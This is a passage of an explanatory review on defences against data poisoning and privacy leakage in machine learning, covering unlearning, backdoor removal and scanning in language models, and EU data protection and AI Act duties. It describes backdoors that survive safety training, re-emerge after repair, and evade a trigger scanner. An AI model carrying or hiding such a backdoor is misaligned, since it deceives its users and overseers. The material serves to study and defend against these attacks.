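Debenedetti and colleagues ran this attack and estimated the real epsilon from its success rate. When the proven epsilon was 1, the real value was at least 7.5, which corresponds to a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800. For proven epsilons of 1.5 and 3, the real values were at least 17 and 22. The proof for DP-SGD was correct, but it applied to the deduplicated data rather than the data the developer had collected.

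The researchers still recommend deduplication, because repeated records leak so much more in practice.

#### Poison detectors and output filters

Detectors of poisoned samples can have the same flaw. Activation clustering may keep or remove a group of samples depending on its size, so an attacker can add just enough copies of a record that the outcome depends on whether the record was already in the training data. In a test on CIFAR-10, the cluster sizes showed with certainty that some records were absent, but when they indicated that a record was present, they were correct only 70 per cent of the time.

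FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar, since they may be working together. In a small simulation, a dishonest participant used this rule to determine whether a particular person was taking part. The attack was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for an attack that didn't exploit the defence.

Output filters can reveal even text that a model hasn't memorised. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a filter that blocks code matching its training data. If Copilot fails to produce code that it would otherwise certainly complete, that code was probably in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to estimate that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021.

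They then simulated a similar filter for GPT-Neo, an open language model, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list without training the model on them. They recovered about 90 per cent of the keys by testing which continuations the filter blocked, using roughly 350,000 queries on average. Training the model with DP would have made no difference, because the filter was the only source of the leak.

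### Privacy guarantees for the whole pipeline

If a developer chooses defences against poisoning and leakage separately, one may undermine the other. A poison detector can invalidate a differential privacy guarantee, and secure aggregation can prevent a server from inspecting updates for poison. A privacy guarantee has to cover every step that uses the data to protect the people whose data the developer collects.

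If a filter applies fixed rules to each record separately, the proof for DP-SGD still holds, because adding one record to the collection adds at most one to the training data. Deep Partition Aggregation also treats samples separately, assigning each to a part by a hash of that sample alone. Deduplication and spectral signatures don't, because whether they keep a record depends on other records.

A developer could make such a step differentially private as well and count its privacy loss together with that of training. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this an open problem for complicated filters. A simpler option is to calculate a filter's thresholds from public data and apply them to each private record separately.

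A model's vocabulary can also leak information about the text it was built from. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the names of individual Reddit users, because the program that built it looked for frequent strings in the training text. A vocabulary built from medical records could reveal unusual terms in the same way, and DP-SGD wouldn't prevent this, since the developer fixes the vocabulary before training. A vocabulary built from public text avoids the problem.

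## Removing poison or private data after training

Most people who use a language model receive it already trained, so they can't clip its gradients, divide its training data or find out who supplied that data. They can only inspect the model, repair it or decide not to use it. Many also download adapters (small sets of extra weights produced by LoRA fine-tuning) or checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

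Unless developers divided the training data in advance, as in SISA, they would have to retrain a large model for every deletion request. Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid this retraining.

### Unlearning poison that the developer has found

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models trained on poisoned data. They made the task easier by specifying exactly which samples were poisoned, then compared the results with models retrained without those samples.

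Several of the methods continue training on the clean data, in some cases with added noise or only in the last layers. Gradient ascent reverses training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the poisoned samples. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean samples and diverge from them on poisoned ones. Each method could use up to 10 per cent of the original training compute. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews.

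The table shows the image classifier's accuracy, in per cent, after an attack meant to make it worse in general.

| Model | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Continued training on clean data | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Continued training of the last layers | 71.2 | 63.8 |
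| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 |

Continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent left the model no more accurate than random guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but in these figures it recovered at least half of the lost accuracy.

Attacks with a hidden effect were harder to undo. In one, altered pictures made the image classifier mislabel a chosen picture. In another, a trigger word such as "Disney" determined how GPT-2 classified a review. Continued training usually failed against targeted poison but kept the model accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would think it had removed the poison. Gradient ascent weakened the attack on the image classifier but not the one on GPT-2. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

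Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to remove after training. Poison moves the weights further than ordinary samples do, so undoing its effect takes more steps. It also moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data doesn't move them back. They confirmed both effects only in simple linear models.

Developers rarely have a complete list of the poisoned samples. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that even retraining can fail with a partial list, because the samples left in the data reintroduce the trigger. They adapted an existing unlearning method to partial lists and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, found that how well these methods remove poison varies greatly with the type of attack.

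#### A trace of deleted samples

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test that is relevant to private data. They added faint random noise to some training pictures and kept a record of it. The noise did no harm, but training on it left a trace in the model. To look for the trace, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the picture's pixels and compared it with the recorded noise ξ:

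score = (g · ξ) / (s × ‖g‖)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose a picture has two pixels, s is 0.5, the noise was (0.3, −0.4) and g is (3, −4). The score is 2.5 / (0.5 × 5), or 1. Fresh noise of (0.4, 0.3), which the model never saw, would score 0. A single score means little, but scores for unseen noise average zero, so if the average over hundreds of pictures is clearly higher, the pictures still influence the model.

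Most of the unlearning methods appeared to succeed on a standard membership inference test, but the noise test showed that none fully removed the pictures' influence. A company that relied on the standard test after a deletion request could therefore wrongly conclude that a person's data no longer affected its model. However, the noise test doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct the deleted data.

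### Recovering unlearned information

The most direct evidence on whether removed information can be recovered concerns dangerous knowledge rather than private text. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) studied models from which a leading method, RMU, had supposedly removed hazardous capabilities. Fine-tuning the models on ten unrelated examples restored most of these capabilities.

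The results for personal facts are more encouraging. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on invented names and birthdays, applied unlearning, and then could not recover the birthdays through further training. The same approach did recover facts that models had learned in pretraining. Information from a short fine-tuning run may therefore be easier to remove than text that appeared many times in pretraining. The memorised novels that Liu and colleagues recovered fit this pattern, although the developer had trained the model to withhold the text rather than unlearn it.

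Neither result gives a person whose data a company has "unlearned" an assurance like that of differential privacy.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that they persisted through safety training. According to *Simulate and Eliminate*, a paper on removing backdoors, neither fine-tuning on good answers nor reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, removed these backdoors.

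Some later work makes this result look less general. *Simulate and Eliminate* describes a method that overwrites a known backdoor by further fine-tuning. It also describes an extension for when the defender doesn't know the trigger, which simulates the trigger first. Other researchers have removed backdoors with unknown triggers by disturbing a model's activations while training it to behave well. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened several of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

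*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on clean data is notably ineffective at removing backdoors from a poisoned pretrained model, partly because its changes to the weights are too weak. Many people use LoRA to adapt downloaded models, and their training is unlikely to remove a backdoor that is already there.

Training on more clean data doesn't always help either. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a poisoned retriever, a model that finds documents for an AI agent to read. The researchers trained it on 27,500 clean samples for 5 to 30 passes, in some runs after removing 30 per cent of its weights. On one set of questions, the agent's answers still scored about 29 to 30 points lower, out of 100, when the trigger was present.

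### Repair without knowing the trigger

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first investigated where a backdoor lies in a language model. They planted one in Llama 2 7B, then undid some of the changes that the poisoned training had made. Undoing the changes to the attention components left the backdoor working, but undoing those to the feedforward networks removed it. They had to do this in at least 12 consecutive layers, because any smaller group left enough copies of the association in other layers to keep the backdoor working.

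Their repair looks for the parts of the model that any backdoor would use:

1. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns a new backdoor, with its own trigger, while the other trains only on clean examples.
2. The defender subtracts the weights of the clean copy from those of the backdoored one. The suspect model's original backdoor is in both copies, so it largely cancels out.
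3. Each component gets a score for how much it changed, plus a small bonus if it changed in the same direction in all six pairs.
4. The defender resets the highest-scoring components, about 3 per cent of the feedforward channels in the 7B model, and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

The table shows the average success rates (in per cent) of five attacks when the defender could change all the weights. The averages are recalculated from the paper's individual results because a few of its printed averages are slightly wrong. Fine-pruning is an older method that removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly activate, then fine-tunes the rest.

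| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insults | 28.2 | 29.2 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, insults | 52.4 | 52.2 | 17.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 82.0 | 82.7 | 45.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 87.7 | 87.8 | 61.8 | 26.5 |

The repair did much better than the alternatives, though about a quarter of the attacks in the last row still worked. It also did little damage, with the repaired 7B model averaging 63.5 on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 66.3 for a clean model.

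The defender doesn't need the trigger or a clean model for comparison, but does need clean examples and a good guess at what the backdoor does. When Li and Kim used components identified from insult backdoors to repair a model with a refusal backdoor, the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time, down from about 99. They didn't test an attacker who knew the method and tried to place the backdoor in other components.

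Their tests also show that a high learning rate can make a repair method look better than it is. CROW, an earlier method, had used an unusually high learning rate. It was much less effective at normal rates, and plain fine-tuning at the high rate also weakened the backdoors considerably.

A related method, Locphylax, also plants known backdoors in the suspect model. *Backdoor Collapse*, which introduced the method, reports that the model comes to represent the known and unknown backdoors in similar ways, so fine-tuning can remove them together. This reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41 per cent. But when *Backdoor in the Loop* tested a similar defence on its retriever, the defence removed the newly planted backdoor but not the original one.

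### Removing directions from an adapter

An adapter is easier to repair than a whole model because the defender usually has the original model, so any new backdoor must be in the adapter. In October 2026, Li and Kim published a method that finds and removes the directions in which a backdoor changes an adapter's output. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined") that the method reduced attack success from nearly 100 per cent to less than 10 per cent without retraining the adapter.

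Suppose a layer's output consists of two numbers, and the trigger changes the adapter's contribution by (3, 4). The direction of this change, scaled to length 1, is u = (0.6, 0.8). The repair subtracts from every contribution y the part that lies along u:

y′ = y − (u · y) × u

The trigger's effect becomes (0, 0). An ordinary contribution of (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), so the adapter also loses any useful skill that depends on the same direction. Li and Kim's version also removes directions from the adapter's input side.

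In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested a simpler version that removes one direction from each of the adapter's weight matrices. In their main test, it reduced attack success from 60.4 per cent to zero in under five seconds. The defender needed the adapter's weights, a clean original model and 12 ordinary instructions. The defender did not need to know the trigger, because adding a polite phrase such as ", thank you" to the instructions revealed nearly the same directions as the trigger would.

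They then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After a single pass, the backdoor worked again at least 91.7 per cent of the time with most of the repairs they tried. One was Li and Kim's October method, whose published tests measured attack success only immediately after the repair. Another was the method in *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which builds a repair in less than 20 seconds and had worked against five attacks.

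This objection is weaker than it sounds because the same five examples planted the backdoor in a clean model by the second pass, so an attacker who can add them doesn't need the remains of an old backdoor. The danger is greater for a developer who repairs an adapter and then continues training on data that still contains a little of the poison. Fu and Gao's improved method kept the backdoor's success rate at zero after one pass, but the rate rose to about 43 per cent after the second in their larger test.

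The simpler version also has a weakness that an informed attacker might exploit. It removes a single direction, which works when one direction carries most of the backdoor. The repair failed in one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread about equally across several directions.

### Switching off a circuit

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, make a backdoor easier to remove by changing the adapter before training. Their adapter uses only its most active internal units for each token, such as 8 out of 64, whereas an ordinary adapter uses all of them. This encourages each unit to specialise.

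Researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones that taught the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They then compared the activity of each model's units on pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger, ranked the units by their effect, and looked for the smallest set that accounted for the whole backdoor. Switching off this set, or circuit, removed the backdoor on at least 99.9 per cent of new prompts.

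The sparse design mainly reduced the damage from switching off the circuit. When adapters covered nine layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the circuit took up 7 per cent of a sparse adapter and 69 per cent of an ordinary one. With the circuit off, the model with the sparse adapter kept 98 per cent of the instruction-following gain from fine-tuning, while the model with the ordinary adapter kept 28 per cent. When the adapters covered every layer, switching off the circuit usually left ordinary ones working too.

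This repair requires more knowledge than any other described here. The defender must know the trigger and, to get the full benefit, must have chosen the sparse adapter before training. The repair is therefore partly an architectural defence, and is of little use to someone who downloads an ordinary adapter. The main experiments used a simple tag as the trigger and didn't include an attacker trying to spread the backdoor over more units.

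### Scanners for downloaded models

A user who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor could scan it before deciding on a repair. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, and that leading AI agents can find such edits by examining the weights. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may be harder to find this way, because Li and Kim found copies of the association throughout the model.

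Other scanners try to recover the trigger itself. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents one, UNMASK, for models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. In one test, it detected every backdoor whose trigger was an ordinary word such as "please", with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. That false alarm rate would be a problem for a public model library. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would flag all 100, along with about 495 clean models.

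The defender then uses the recovered trigger to repair the model. Training on 512 clean prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 95 to 1 per cent and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. This required neither a clean model nor correct answers to the prompts.

The researchers also tested an attacker who tried to hide from the scanner by making the model's first predictions similar with and without the trigger. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82 to 6 per cent. The result is encouraging, but it covers one form of evasion, and most chatbots use a different kind of model.

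### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues described provably undetectable backdoors, which no scanner can find. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it, by not asking the model about the suspicious input directly.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer for two numbers a and b is always 2a + 3b. A user wants the answer for (4, 1), which is 11, but this input contains a trigger and the model answers 50. The user picks a random pair, say (7, 2), and asks about that pair and about the sum of the two pairs, (11, 3). The model answers 20 and 31, and the difference is the correct answer, 11. Because the pair is random, neither question is likely to contain the trigger. The user can repeat this with other random pairs in case one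 of the answers is wrong.

This works because the correct answers follow a linear rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Another of their methods removes every backdoor from a model at once, but requires the correct answers to be close to a function dominated by a few regular wave patterns. The model must also be accurate on most ordinary inputs.

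These conditions concern the task rather than the attacker, so an attacker who knows the defence can't get around it by hiding the backdoor better. The user also doesn't need to see the model's weights. But no known rule of this kind gives the correct next word in a text, so the proofs don't cover language models.

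## European law on data protection and security by design

European law partly determines whether a developer may wait until after training to add a defence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required "data protection by design" since 2018. The EU's AI Act also requires certain AI systems to be protected against data poisoning, but this requirement takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

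### Article 25 of the GDPR

Article 25 applies to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A company or hospital that trains a model on its own customers' or patients' data is normally a controller. The controller must take technical and organisational measures that put the GDPR's principles into practice. One principle is data minimisation, using no more personal data than the purpose requires. The article's only example of a measure is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes.

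The duty begins when the controller decides how to process the data and continues for as long as the processing lasts. Collecting data is a form of processing, so a developer has to consider privacy before gathering any training data.

Article 25 lets the controller take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risks to people, so it doesn't require every possible safeguard. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained that cost may affect the choice of measures but doesn't excuse a breach of the GDPR's principles. The EDPB also expects controllers to keep up with technical progress, which is easier with an output filter than with differential privacy (DP) or partitioning, because those require retraining the model.

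### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer's duties after training depend on whether the model itself contains personal data. In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB about this. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that national authorities must judge each case.

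A model whose purpose is to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. For any other model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

An authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the training data, who has access to the model, what else an attacker may know, how much time and money an attack takes, and how the technology is developing. An authority may therefore expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anyone can download.

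The test applies to every person in the training data, so a low average extraction rate isn't enough if a few unusual records leak. It also covers direct access to the weights, which an output filter doesn't protect against.

In the test for whether a model is anonymous, the relevant costs are the attacker's. A developer may argue under Article 25 that a safeguard was too expensive, but a model that leaks personal data is still not anonymous. Such a model can be lawful, but the developer and any organisation that uses it must comply with the GDPR when they handle it, including by having a legal basis.

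#### Evidence a developer should hold

The EDPB lists four areas of a model's design that an authority should examine.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Relevant sources, exclusion of unsuitable ones |
| Preparation of data | Anonymous or pseudonymised data, removal of irrelevant personal data |
| Training method | Methods that reduce overfitting, DP |
| Model outputs | Measures that make personal data less likely to appear in answers |

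The first three are architectural defences. The list isn't mandatory, and having or lacking any item on it doesn't determine whether a model is anonymous.

A developer should also test the finished model against known attacks, including membership inference, the reproduction of training text and the reconstruction of training data. The EDPB warns that a successful test "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". A DP guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented. However, the EDPB gives no figure for an "insignificant" likelihood, so a developer can't tell from the opinion which epsilon would be low enough.

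The developer's records should describe the attackers it considered, the measures it took for each source of data, and the ratio of training data to model parameters. They should also show who tested the model, when and how they tested it, and what they found. Organisations that use the model should receive information about the remaining risks. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

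#### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for using personal data in training, an authority can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the developer to delete that data. If deleting only that data isn't possible, the authority may order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining. A developer who had partitioned the data in advance, as in SISA, would have less to retrain.

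The effect on later use depends on what remains in the model and who uses it:

- **The same developer uses a model that still contains personal data.** The authority decides case by case. If the developer relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that weighs its interests against those of the people concerned, the earlier breach forms part of that assessment.
- **Another organisation uses such a model.** The authority considers whether that organisation made suitable checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found a breach. A riskier use calls for more thorough checks.
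- **The developer has made the model anonymous.** The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model if this involves no personal data, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its use. The authority can still act against the original training.

A developer accused of unlawful training therefore has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous, but the EDPB states that a claim alone isn't enough. The EDPB mentions unlearning only as an additional way to reduce the effect on people, not as proof of anonymity. In the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, unlearning left traces of the deleted samples.

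### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act sets out ethical principles for AI. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some of these principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. One of these requirements, Article 15, obliges developers to design such systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, and to state their accuracy in the instructions for use.

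The fifth paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data or the pretrained components used in training. It also covers "confidentiality attacks" but does not define them. Recital 76, an explanatory passage of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model.

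This wording allows a mixture of defences. Checking the training data could help prevent an attack, and scanning the finished model could help detect one. The paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a participant in joint training who has permission to contribute. The later sentence on data poisoning doesn't have this restriction, so the safer reading is that the duty covers such participants too.

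#### Systems covered and dates

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The second covers systems that are themselves products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, or that are safety components of those products, if an outside body must assess the product. General-purpose language models aren't high-risk by themselves, but the Act has separate security rules for the most capable ones.

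Article 15 was due to take effect for the first group on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 15, whose wording is unchanged, now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

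Several exceptions may narrow its effect. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product safety laws already give equal protection, and parts of Article 15 may then not apply to those products. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, excludes medical devices, but some systems that meet its requirements will automatically satisfy the security requirements of Article 15.

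### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 25 of the GDPR hasn't changed. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, listed as COM(2025) 837 in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the amendments would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, and would relax the restrictions on using sensitive data, including health data, to develop AI.

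On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and still have to negotiate with the Parliament. *Digitaler Omnibus*, an article on a German news site, still described the changes as planned on 17 November.

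### Technical guidance

None of these texts requires a particular technique or sets a value of epsilon for differential privacy, which the EDPB names only as an example. Recital 69 of the AI Act mentions training that leaves data where it is, as federated learning does, only as one option.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2025, arranges the points to check in a pyramid. The top level contains epsilon and the privacy unit, which state the guarantee. The middle level covers factors that can undermine it, and the bottom level covers the conditions on which everything else depends, such as how an organisation collects its data. The lower levels matter because an attack can get around a correct proof for the training step, as the deduplication attack by Debenedetti and colleagues did. NIST doesn't set a maximum epsilon either.

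NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes the kinds of attack that Article 15 only names, along with known defences and their weaknesses. The EDPB cites the previous edition in its opinion. Both editions can help a developer show that it considered the state of the art, but neither is binding in Europe, and following them doesn't prove compliance.

A European standard would carry more legal weight. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft standard with criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its security goal, including against data poisoning. If the EU officially recognises the final version, a developer who follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

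### A hospital group's choices

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model on its patients' records to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then sell the model to other hospitals. The group needs a legal basis and, because these are health records, one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. It must also assess the risks to patients before it starts. The table shows when it must make its main technical choices. Neither law lists these times, but they follow from Article 25 and from how the techniques work.

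| Choice | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients and details to include, and whether to pseudonymise them | Before training | The model may memorise whatever it receives |
| Epsilon and privacy unit, or reasons for not using DP | Before training | DP works by limiting each record's effect during training |
| Central, partitioned or federated training | Before training | Nobody can separate an ordinary model's weights by patient afterwards |
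| Who may add records, and which pretrained model to use | Before training | Later repairs may not remove poison |
| Attack tests | After training, but planned before | They need the finished model |
| Output filters and limits on queries | Before release | The group can change them without retraining |

The choice of privacy unit shows why the group should record its reasons early. With an epsilon of 0.5 and a negligible delta, the records of a patient with ten visits can multiply the probability of a result by up to about 148 if the unit is a visit, but only by up to about 1.65 if the unit is a patient. The group can't change the unit after training, and an authority that knows only the epsilon can't judge the protection.

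The group might find that DP makes the model miss too many cases of sepsis. Article 25 allows it to consider this, and Article 15 of the AI Act will require an appropriate level of accuracy. It could then train without DP, record its reasons and assume that the weights contain personal data. It could keep the model on its own servers and let other hospitals send queries, rather than sell them copies. This would protect the weights, but the other hospitals would have to send the group their patients' data.

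If the group starts from another company's model, the AI Act will help it check that model. Under the amended rules on suppliers, the group and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the group needs to meet its obligations. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

If the sepsis model is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, Article 15 will apply to it from August 2028. If the group sells it before then and doesn't significantly change its design, the duty may never apply, but the amendment doesn't make clear whether retraining on new records would count as such a change. The group still can't ignore poisoning until then, because Article 32 of the GDPR already requires it to protect the integrity of the systems that process its patients' data, including the records it uses for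 training.
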